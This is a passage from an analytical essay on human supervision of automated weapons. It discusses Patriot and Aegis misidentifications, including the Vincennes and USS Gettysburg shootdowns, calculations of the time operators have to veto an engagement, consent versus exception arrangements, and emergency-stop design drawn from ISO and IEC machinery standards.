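A crew like that has the controls to stop the system but doesn't know enough to see when it should, so Hawley counts the system as fully automated in practice. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong engagement. Hawley says the batteries in the F/A-18 incident were in automatic mode, so Kahn and colleagues may mean the Tornado incident. If so, that case supports Hawley's claim particularly well, because the rule requiring a person's consent was in force, but the person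 who consented added no independent judgement.

Other organisations took much longer than the US Army to train people for similar work. Hawley and colleagues estimated that an American officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's engagements in about eight months, and an enlisted assistant in about nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, including time in junior positions, and American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. The difference in relevant training was even larger, because the American enlisted course spent more than half its time on maintenance. These figures are about 20 years old. They also don't include error rates, so they can't show that longer training would have saved the aircraft.

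After the 2003 losses, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added similar situations to its training, and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But by 2017 Hawley had seen no substantial increase in training time, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

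Soldiers themselves were less worried about automation bias. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and had them rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. On a scale where 8 was the worst, "incomplete understanding of how the system works" averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0 and came second from last. Most said the Army's warnings had ensured they would not simply go along with the machine.

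The training may have worked, or the soldiers may not recognise their own bias, and interviews can't show which. The Army's technical specialists ranked automation bias higher than other soldiers did, so complacency is a reasonable suspicion, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. The two problems are also connected, because an operator who doesn't know how a radar fault changes the picture has little basis for rejecting a label, however often someone has warned her not to trust it blindly.

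### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy system that tracks aircraft and missiles and directs a warship's weapons. Aegis has modes much like Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic ones.

The Army and Navy used these modes differently. In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in automatic mode. In its training material, the Navy tells them that parts of the system may fail and that they are responsible. Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine, staffing and training can create or limit automation bias, even when the equipment is similar.

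This is plausible, and it would explain why replacing a machine without changing the organisation might achieve little. The evidence is stronger for the difference in rules than for any difference in results. A ship also has more people than a battery's control station and sails among different traffic, so organisation is not the only difference. A 1991 Navy manual they cite is less reassuring than they suggest. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting other aircraft to look at an unidentified contact, but if time is short and no correct reply comes, it tells sailors to assume that the contact is an enemy. So in the most dangerous case, sailors who distrust the equipment would reach the same conclusion as those who trust it.

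### USS Vincennes

The Navy's approach had already failed once, with far more deaths than Patriot's errors caused in 2003. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing, and the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied the correct altitude, but the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

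Investigators attributed the crew's error largely to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread whatever doesn't fit. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, describes two other possible explanations. The crew may have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance from the ship for its altitude, or they may have read the altitude of a different aircraft.

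That second possibility comes from a reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer. Aegis gave each track a number, and the airliner's was first 4474. The system may then have switched it to 4131, a number that another American ship had entered for the same aircraft, and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Nothing alerted the crew to the change, and anyone who asked about 4474 would have learned that it was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft.

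Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation. If Dotterway is right, this description is misleading, because the crew believed what the system showed them about 4474. Either way, the crew drew a false conclusion from accurate data. Keeping people in charge of a decision doesn't help if they can't easily tell which object a number belongs to, or whether the number is rising or falling.

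The display made the second question harder to answer than necessary. It showed altitude but not how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work that out during a battle by subtracting earlier readings from later ones. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the mid-1970s for an indicator showing the rate of change. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind, and he recalls eventually screaming at his boss about the indicator.

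*Machine Failing* uses this history to argue that procurement contributed more to the accident than accounts of the crew's mistakes suggest. The Navy bought Aegis through a "waterfall" process, in which a contractor writes down the requirements, builds the system and tests it near the end. Jaffe remembers that the Navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours. Operators could report problems only once it was too late or too expensive to fix them. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported that Aegis tests had been unrealistic because crews could work out roughly what the test targets would be, where they would come from and when they would arrive.

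The audit is good evidence because its interviews took place before the accident. Jaffe's recollection is weaker because he had lost the argument. According to the article, the Navy's 153-page investigation mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. This shows what the investigators focused on, but not that RCA was to blame. Other Aegis crews used the same kind of display without shooting down an airliner, so the display can't be the whole explanation.

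Hawley largely agrees with the argument about procurement. He describes the same waterfall process at Patriot, and told *Machine Failing* about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Training and procurement are therefore better seen as causes that make each other worse, because a poor display produces more misunderstandings and a crew trained in rote drills is less likely to catch them.

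### What might help

Realistic failure drills have the most official support. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot exercises to include confusing situations that crews did not know about in advance. After more than ten years of research following the Vincennes incident, the Navy similarly concluded that Aegis crews needed practice in adapting to the unexpected as a team. Hawley and colleagues warn that a surprise soon becomes routine once it enters the training program. Crews may then learn to recognise the errors of 2003 but miss new ones.

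The experimental evidence for drills is mixed. The same report describes results from Christopher Wickens and colleagues in which people coped with imperfect automation as long as they knew beforehand how it tended to fail. This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias, but training can reduce errors without eliminating them. The benefit also depends on someone telling the crew about the faults, which didn't happen aboard USS Gettysburg before its 2024 shootdown. Drills probably help most with the failures they cover, and the Army's continuing trouble with unscripted tests is consistent with this.

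A display that showed why the computer classified a track as it did would address the soldiers' main complaint. Beside the label "missile", it could list the speed and angle of descent that matched, anything that didn't match, and whether the IFF equipment was working. The psychologist Gary Klein has argued that software that filters information can keep experts from seeing the clues they would use and keep beginners from learning them. None of the Patriot research described here tested such a display on crews. However, Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which people checked the underlying information less carefully once the machine suggested a decision, so showing the reasons might help more if they appeared before the recommendation, or if the display gave the contrary evidence the same prominence.

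Rotation has better laboratory support, at least against declining attention. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which people responded more and more slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, and faster again after an interruption at 40 minutes. But changing operators every half hour would mean 23 handovers in a 12-hour shift, and each new operator would need time to understand the air battle. Staggering the changes, so that one of two people always knows the situation, would lessen this problem. Rotation would do little about automation bias, because a rested operator may trust the label just as much.

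Injecting test events makes targets more frequent. In the network of 200 sensors described earlier, about one alert in 2,000 is real. Adding two convincing test alerts a day would raise the share that deserve a response to about 1 percent. Players in the luggage game found most items that appeared more often than that, though the figures for guards at a fence would probably differ. Because the owner knows the right answer to each test, the tests would also give an operator feedback and show which kinds of event she tends to miss.

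Testing a weapons crew with simulated tracks is dangerous because somebody may mistake the test for an attack, or an attack for the test. *Machine Failing* attributes the false American warning of a Soviet missile attack in 1979 partly to training data that had entered the live system. A missile battery should therefore inject simulated tracks only while something independent of the software prevents its launchers from firing. The timing of the tests must also be unpredictable, or crews will be alert for them and bored the rest of the time.

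Operators can keep some of their skill if they regularly take work back from the machine. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people performed better when control moved between person and machine than when the division of work stayed fixed. A Patriot crew could do this with simulated tracks during quiet periods. This would not give them experience of long, uneventful monitoring, which Drzymala and colleagues found hard to reproduce outside a deployment because crews in training rarely watch for that long. Drzymala and colleagues make seven proposals for better training, including teaching crews why the system acts as it does, but these come from interviews, not trials.

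### When nobody can check every missile

Hawley considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, but he would keep automatic mode for mass missile attacks.

These views are compatible if the crew's most important judgement comes before the attack. The crew can decide which kinds of target the system may engage by itself, in which part of the sky, and when to withdraw that permission. They can make these decisions while rested, with information from other units, and without having to spot one wrong label among dozens. A permission that suits a mass attack is much more dangerous when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft, as in 2003. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience which situations they can trust the system in.

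This doesn't solve the case of a single ballistic missile arriving among friendly aircraft, which was close to what crews faced in 2003. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own permission for each engagement. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for it. Hawley thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came.

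## How much time there is to stop an engagement

An operator has little time to stop an engagement, because the system may fire before she finishes checking the target. The veto window runs from the moment a person can first know of a planned engagement to the last moment anyone can stop it.

### Twenty seconds out of fifty

Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km away, closing at 600 metres a second. The missile will hit in 50 seconds. The computer needs 8 seconds to classify the track and 2 seconds to show the operator that it plans to fire. The interceptor must leave at least 20 seconds before impact, or it will meet the missile too close to the site it is defending. The operator gets the rest:

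V = R/v − c − d − L = 30,000/600 − 8 − 2 − 20 = 20 seconds.

Here R is the distance at detection, v the closing speed, c the classification time, d the display delay and L the interceptor's lead time. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the window depends on detection distance. If the radar detects the missile at 24 km instead of 30 km, a reduction of one fifth, the operator has half as much time to stop the engagement.

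| Threat | Distance at detection | Time to impact | Veto window | Time per track if four arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 600 m/s | 30 km | 50 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| Missile at 600 m/s | 24 km | 40 s | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| Missile at 1,000 m/s | 30 km | 30 s | none | none |
| Drone at 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 s | 70 s | 17.5 s |

Slow drones leave more time even when the radar detects them late, but they often come in larger groups. With twenty drones, the supervisor would have 3.5 seconds for each.

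In practice, an operator has to check four tracks one at a time. If a proper check takes ten seconds and she has time for only two, the other two reach their deadline unchecked. The system then fires at both in automatic mode and at neither in semi-automatic mode. If the tracks arrive at different times, she can do better by checking the most urgent first, as in the queue model.

If a faster computer classified an object in 4 seconds instead of 8, the supervisor would have 4 more seconds to veto the engagement. But the classification might be less accurate, because the computer would have half as long to watch the object's path.

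The calculation also assumes that the system waits until the last moment to fire. A commander may prefer to fire earlier, to leave time for a second shot if the first misses. Suppose the interceptor averages 900 metres a second and the crew needs 4 seconds to see whether it has missed. To allow a second shot 20 seconds before impact, the first must leave 40 seconds before impact. The plan appears on the operator's screen at that same moment, so allowing time for a second shot reduces her veto window to zero.

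### What a person can do in that time

Someone who is expecting a light to come on can press a button within about a quarter of a second of seeing it, so pressing the stop button takes very little of a 20-second window. Noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is take much longer.

Bertuccelli estimates 10 to 60 seconds for checking and identifying a track in Patriot, so 20 seconds would cover only the quicker cases. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation with four drones, people took 82 seconds on average to solve a problem, and problems they had not noticed waited 264 seconds. They were rearranging a mission, which is harder than answering yes or no, so a veto would probably take less than 82 seconds. The delay in noticing is more worrying, because a veto also depends on somebody looking at the right track.

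In 20 seconds an operator might repeat an IFF query, look at the flight path, and ask a colleague one question if the colleague answers immediately. The crew that attacked the Tornado had about a minute and queried it twice. A short window is much more useful to an operator who already has a reason for doubt, such as knowing that a friendly aircraft is due on that route, than to one who starts with only the label on the screen.

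The crew has a second, shorter period to stop the engagement after launch if it can abort the missile in flight, as a Patriot crew can. In the example, an interceptor launched 20 seconds before impact meets its target after 8 seconds. If an abort takes 2 seconds to work, the crew has 6 seconds to order it. The early shot flies for 16 seconds, which gives the crew 14 seconds to order an abort. Waiting to fire still gives the crew more time in total, with 20 seconds before launch and 6 after it.

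The launch also alerts people who knew nothing of the plan, including the pilot of the aircraft under attack. If the launch is a mistake, they might recognise that at once, but they still have to reach somebody who can stop the missile. A crew that wrongly aborts a late shot may have no time to launch another, so it will want good evidence before aborting.

### Consent and exception against a deadline

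If the operator had time to check every proposed engagement, it would matter little whether she worked by consent or by exception. When she does not finish checking an engagement, by default it does not go ahead if she works by consent, but does if she works by exception.

Suppose a system proposes 100 engagements and the operator has time to check half of them. She recognises 80 percent of the friendly aircraft she checks and never rejects a real missile. The table compares a mass attack with a quieter period in which 18 percent of the proposals are wrong, as in 2003.

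| The 100 proposals | Arrangement | Friendly aircraft fired on | Missiles not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 missiles, 2 aircraft | Consent | 0.2 | 49 |
| 98 missiles, 2 aircraft | Exception | 1.2 | 0 |
| 82 missiles, 18 aircraft | Consent | 1.8 | 41 |
| 82 missiles, 18 aircraft | Exception | 10.8 | 0 |

In the mass attack, the system fires on one more friendly aircraft under exception than under the other arrangement, and engages 49 more missiles. In the quieter period, it fires on nine more friendly aircraft and engages 41 more missiles. Few commanders would leave 41 missiles unopposed to avoid firing on nine aircraft. But if they can find enough people to check everything, the number of friendly aircraft fired on in the quieter period falls to 3.6 under either arrangement, and every missile is engaged.

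The table assumes that the operator checks equally well either way, which experiments only partly support. In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had 12 people search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, which they controlled manually, by consent or by exception. Some received advice that was always right, and others received advice that was right 95 percent of the time, without knowing this beforehand. People performed best by consent. The effect on their workload depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

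That result favours consent, but the group was small and the operators did not have to decide within seconds whether to shoot something down. It also doesn't show that automation generally makes supervisors perform worse. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that automated different amounts of a supervisory task. People performed both the main task and a second task better with the aids than without them.

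One weakness of consent is that people may agree to something they have not understood. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them new clearances. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance asked for incompatible things or because the aircraft's automation carried out a sensible clearance inappropriately.

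The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation caused the problem, and most often missed cases where it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that when a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction on the old approach. Pilots often miss the deletion because they tend to check for the changes they asked for. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

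An operator who approves a missile launch may have the same trouble. She agrees to "engage track 12", but the computer may also have merged two tracks or chosen a battery whose missile will fly through a friendly route. A request for consent should therefore show what approval will change. That takes time to read, and an operator under pressure may approve without reading it. If she approves everything she has no time to check, consent gives the same results in the table as exception.

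### The missiles from USS Gettysburg

The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, it fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The Navy published its investigation a year later.

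The cruiser had operated with the ships it was protecting on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined them three days earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It took no part in planning that evening's strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser's captain told investigators this surprised him, and that he called his superiors to raise his concern. As the aircraft came back, some messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

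The equipment that might have corrected them was faulty. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had worked badly for weeks. It failed completely for about three hours that evening and came back a little over two hours before the shooting. The cruiser's IFF had several intermittent faults. Sometimes it displayed old replies, and sometimes it failed to match replies with the shared radar picture. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF wasn't working properly. Landing the ship's helicopter had also reduced the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the engagements, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble too.

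The crew first labelled the two jets unknown and then mistook them for cruise missiles. They did not know about the IFF fault, so they had no reason to discount the lack of a friendly reply.

The two missiles left the ship between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. universal time, according to the Navy's report. The crew of the first jet initially thought the missile was going after a drone, but ejected when they saw it turn towards them. A minute later the second crew saw another missile coming, switched on their afterburners and nearly ejected too. Nobody stopped the missile, but its motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

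At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes" after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet, but did not fire at it.

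The time to veto the launches was shorter than those five minutes, because both took place within about the first minute. An order in the third or fourth minute would have saved neither aircraft, though it could still have protected the third jet and anyone else on the way home. To save the second jet, someone would have had to intervene between the two launches or in the few seconds when they might have aborted the missile in flight.

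Investigators judged the captain's decision to shoot wrong on the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The investigators also wrote that he had little grasp of what was happening and that his team could not help him regain it. Because the captain decided to fire, the incident is better evidence about people who act on a mistaken understanding of the situation and then have to stop than about machines that fire by themselves.

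The Navy's short public account is narrower than the investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and insisting when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16 in connection with the shootdown. But Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. A crew on another ship with the same fault could have had the same false picture, however well its members worked together.

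Officials repeatedly said the incident could have been prevented despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). That seems fair, although most of the chances to prevent it came before the cruiser fired.

### Would another minute have helped?

Another minute would probably have helped the Tornado a great deal in 2003, because the computer was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. It might have helped the first jet over the Red Sea less. The cruiser's crew believed that their IFF worked and that all their own aircraft had landed, and another minute looking at the same screen would not have corrected either belief.

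Other people had the information the captain needed. Investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The carrier's crew was expecting the jets, and others knew about the faults in the cruiser's equipment. Either a warning on the captain's display that IFF was unreliable or a list of aircraft still in the air would have helped him more than extra seconds.

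By the second launch, the staff had heard that friendly aircraft were under fire, but no order followed. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that subordinate commanders have some leeway, but their superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous.

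Although the authority to stop the engagement was clear on paper, the admiral, the battle watch captain and the cruiser's captain were all in a position to act, and each could assume that another would. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Someone shouting over a busy radio circuit also may not know which ship has fired or what number the ship has given his aircraft.

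A navy could deal with this by letting anyone on watch order a brief pause in firing, while only a commander could lift it. The person ordering it would not need to know which track was wrong, because the pause would cover them all. Whether the pause is safe depends on the veto window. A ten-second pause does no harm if the ship has 20 seconds left before it must fire, but it lets a real missile through if the ship has only five. An enemy who got onto the circuit could also call a pause during an attack. But a plea from a pilot is unusually good evidence of a mistake, because a cruise missile doesn't make radio calls, and the Navy could reasonably have wanted everyone who heard the plea to stop firing before checking it.

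More radar range would give the crew more time to stop an engagement, and better fault reporting would make their picture more accurate, but the staff would still not have known who should give the order. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed off on the investigation that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency. He could have made that assessment days earlier, when no missile was in the air.

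### Limits set before activation

When the veto window is too short for a proper check, limiting a weapon's area, operating time and target types can still reduce the number of wrong targets it encounters.

Suppose a drone searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours. Let λ (lambda) be the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, and f the chance that the drone mistakes one for its target. The expected number of mistakes is then

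fλAT,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−fλAT). With two vehicles per square kilometre per hour and a 1 percent error rate, a three-hour search of 10 square kilometres encounters 60 vehicles and has a 45 percent chance of a mistake. A 20-minute search of one square kilometre encounters less than one vehicle on average, and the chance falls to 0.7 percent. The software is no better in the smaller search. Area and duration multiply each other, so moderate cuts in both have a large effect.

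Smaller limits also mean missing real targets, unless the commander knows where the targets are. They help most when she has just seen enemy vehicles in a particular place and no civilians near them. Her knowledge goes out of date as people move, which is another reason to keep the time short.

A Swedish demonstration in the winter of 2026 shows such limits in practice. A drone searched for vehicles, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The software chose the target, but Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that it relied on a human-drawn map. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, people also set the mission's parameters in advance, someone pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by to take over. The search took about 200 seconds and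 the whole mission less than 320.

The pilot therefore had less than two minutes between the end of the search and the strike. That is a long time to veto a strike compared with the time available in a missile attack, but the pilot could use it only if they could see what the drone had chosen and still had a link to it. The drone's makers present its ability to complete the mission without communications as an advantage against jamming. In a jammed area, however, the pilot might be unable to stop the drone after pressing the start button.

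*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the Swedish company behind the software, describes a related Arctic demonstration in more detail. The software scored each detected object on criteria that people could set for the mission, and kept updating the ranking. If an object with a higher score came into view, the drone could change targets without human approval. It could estimate a vehicle's position to within one or two metres, which is useful for hitting the vehicle but does not show whether the software has recognised it correctly.

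To judge such criteria before starting a mission, a person has to imagine everything in the area that might satisfy them. A boundary on a map also depends on the drone's navigation. If the navigation is wrong by a kilometre, the boundary is too, and the drone may cross the intended boundary without registering a violation.

The limits can also be bad. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia let software choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. They think the operators sent the drone to the general area of the petrol station, where it probably picked out the propane tanks because its developers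 had trained it to recognise such objects. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that drones recovered in the region had no communication antennas.

The evidence comes from one side in a war, and wreckage can't show exactly what the software was aiming at. But if the investigators are right, the drone had limits on both the place and the type of target, and it may have obeyed them. It had no antenna, so operators had no window to veto an attack after launch. Limits set in advance protect civilians only if the people who set them are trying to protect civilians and know what else is in the area.

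### Approval in name only?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that in Ukraine the volume of targets and the speed of fighting have already worn away the conditions that make human approval meaningful. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers does not fire weapons. Ukrainian officials describe it as a filter, and people still confirm the targets. The article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they can't meaningfully check.

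Five people could check 12,000 targets in a week if they spent one minute on each, which would take 200 hours in total. At five minutes each, the work would take 25 people, which is not many for a country at war. But more people would be needed during the busiest hours. If a tenth of the week's targets appeared during one hour of heavy fighting, one-minute checks would occupy 20 people at once. A minute may also be far too short if the analyst has only the picture that the software has already labelled.

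The article argues for dropping individual approval for some weapons. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones are designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The article would reserve individual approval for slower, high-stakes decisions. This division is sensible as long as the interceptors fly where there are few friendly or civilian aircraft.

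Ukraine's forces could use their own records to tell whether the analysts' approval is still a real check. They could measure how long analysts look at each target, how many targets they reject, and how often they catch wrong targets planted to test them. If the software is wrong about one target in 20 and an analyst rejects one in 1,000, he is letting through at least 98 percent of its mistakes.

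## How an emergency override is built

An operator who recognises a wrong engagement in time still needs a control that stops it. According to Bertuccelli, the Patriot operator has an engage button and an override directly in front of them. A crew can also stop a weapon by radio order, by changing its mode or by cutting its power. These overrides act at different points between the computer's decision and the missile's impact, and each leaves part of the system running.

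### What each override leaves running

| Override | What it stops | What keeps running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break engage | The attack on one track | The radar and all other engagements | Order the engagement again, if there is time |
| Hold fire | Further launches, at one target or at all of them | The radar and the labelling of tracks | A commander lifts the order |
| Abort or destruct | One missile in flight | Everything else, including the label that led to the launch | Impossible, so the crew must launch another missile |
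| Launchers to standby | All launches from those launchers | The computer's engagement logic, in whatever mode the crew has chosen | Return the launchers to ready |
| Automatic to semi-automatic | Launches that nobody has authorised | Missiles in flight, and launches with consent | Switch the mode back |
| Power off | The whole unit, including its radar | Missiles in flight that can guide themselves | Restart and check the equipment |

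The details vary between systems, but an override is often inadequate because it leaves part of the system running. If a crew destroys a missile in flight to protect a friendly aircraft, the computer may still label the aircraft's track as a threat. In automatic mode it could then fire a second missile at the aircraft, so the crew must also break the engagement or correct the label. Switching to semi-automatic mode prevents the next unauthorised launch but does not stop a missile already in flight.

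Crews also give these orders by voice, but the spoken terms are less exact than the buttons. *Appendix A Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, a glossary of radio terms in a military flying textbook, defines "hold fire" as an emergency order to stop firing on a designated target and destroy any missiles in flight. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms long defined it without mentioning a particular target. In the same dictionary, "cease fire" lets missiles in flight continue. By that definition, an officer who called "cease fire" just after USS Gettysburg fired at its second jet in 2024 would have let the missile continue toward the jet.

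"Abort" has an even looser meaning. In *Multiservice Brevity Codes* it can mean ending an action, an attack, an event or a whole mission, while a Patriot crew can abort a single missile. Each emergency command needs one meaning, and the crew needs to have practised what it does on their own equipment.

### The rules for machines

Makers of industrial machinery follow standard rules for emergency stops. The main set is *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, which the International Organization for Standardization has had under periodic review since October 2025.

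Under this standard, a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop must always be available and take priority over every other function in every operating mode, without disabling protection such as fire suppression. Once pressed, it latches, meaning it stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may work on the stopped parts until then. The reset must not restart the machine, which someone has to do as a separate step.

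ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, ranks it below technical protection and changes to the machine's construction because a person has to trigger it. A saw with a stop button still needs a blade guard, and by the same reasoning, a missile battery with a good override still needs sound classification criteria and working IFF.

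ISO wrote these rules for industrial machines, and weapon designers may have good reasons to depart from them. The rules are still a useful checklist, because a designer who drops one should be able to explain what replaces it.

A companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission covers how a machine comes to rest. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), or IEC 60204-1, applies to single machines and to groups that work together. It has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises:

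- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment.

Cutting the power can create a new danger. Leuze gives the example of an unbraked vertical part that drops under its own weight after the compressed air is off. Similarly, if a quadcopter's motors stop at 100 metres, it hits the ground about four and a half seconds later, at up to 44 metres a second. If it was flying at 15 metres a second, it lands nearly 70 metres further on. In a category 1 stop, it would land before switching off its motors, which is usually better, but not if there is a crowd below. Hovering is a category 2 stop, which ISO doesn't accept for emergencies, and it lasts only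 as long as the battery.

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by stopping the weapon and the aircraft separately. The drone can cut power to its weapon release at once and keep its motors running until it has landed. The operator then has no reason to hesitate over where the drone will fall.

### One button for fifty drones

ISO uses the term "span of control" for the part of the machinery that a stop device controls. By default, each device must stop the whole machine. A designer may divide the machinery into several spans if, for example, stopping everything would create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily.

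IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide, quotes the conditions for letting an emergency stop button stop only part of a machine. People at each button must be able to tell which part it stops and easily connect the button with the hazard. Pressing it must not increase the risk in any part or prevent someone from stopping another part.

Suppose one operator supervises fifty armed drones in five groups of ten, and one drone turns towards the wrong target. To stop only that drone, she has to pick the right symbol out of fifty. To stop its group, she only needs to know which group it is in. She can stop all fifty without identifying it, but that also interrupts 49 drones that may be doing what they should, including any that are protecting soldiers.

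Restarting is harder than stopping. ISO requires a machine's instructions to say that someone must inspect it for the cause of the stop before resetting it. If the operator spends 12 seconds on each drone, she needs ten minutes to check all fifty. A single command could release them in a second, but it would release the faulty drone too. Letting her release the drones in groups of ten would be better. If she knows which group contains the faulty drone and can check each of the other groups as a whole in 12 seconds, she can return forty drones to work in under a minute, then check the remaining ten individually in two minutes.

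The standard assumes that the person at the button is near the machine. It requires designers to base each span partly on the visible area and on whether people could recognise danger by sight, sound or smell. A supervisor in another building can rely only on her screen, so it has to show which drones each button would stop and update when drones change groups. A button marked "Group 3" is misleading if the software moved two of that group's drones to Group 4 a minute ago.

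She also needs to see which drones have carried out the stop command. If each drone has a 99 percent chance of doing so, and failures are independent, the chance that all fifty will is only 61 percent. The screen should therefore show separately whether the station has sent the command, whether each drone has received it and whether each drone has carried it out. At the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, the control system showed a valve as open while it was shut. A drone that only reports the command it received could mislead its operator in the same way. Direct measurements, such as motor speed or the state of the firing circuit, are better evidence.

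A controlled stop takes time, so a drone that is still moving may already be carrying out the stop command. The software needs a deadline after which it treats the drone as having failed to stop. It can then show the operator the one drone that failed, instead of leaving the operator to compare fifty symbols. A lost radio link can also leave a drone's state unknown, and the display should not show that drone as stopped.

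A disconnected portable stop button looks much like a working one. According to IDEC, ISO requires makers of detachable and wireless control stations to prevent this confusion, for example by lighting the active button, covering the inactive one or providing proper storage for the station. At least one working stop must also remain permanently available on the machine. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) adds requirements for illuminated buttons that change colour to show whether they are active. A permanent button on a drone is little help once it is in the air. An operator who has handed her drones to a colleague needs her tablet to show that its stop button is inactive, or she may press it and wrongly believe that she has stopped them.

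### The shootdown near Karbala

Before a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, its launchers had been on standby, which served as an improvised override. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch.

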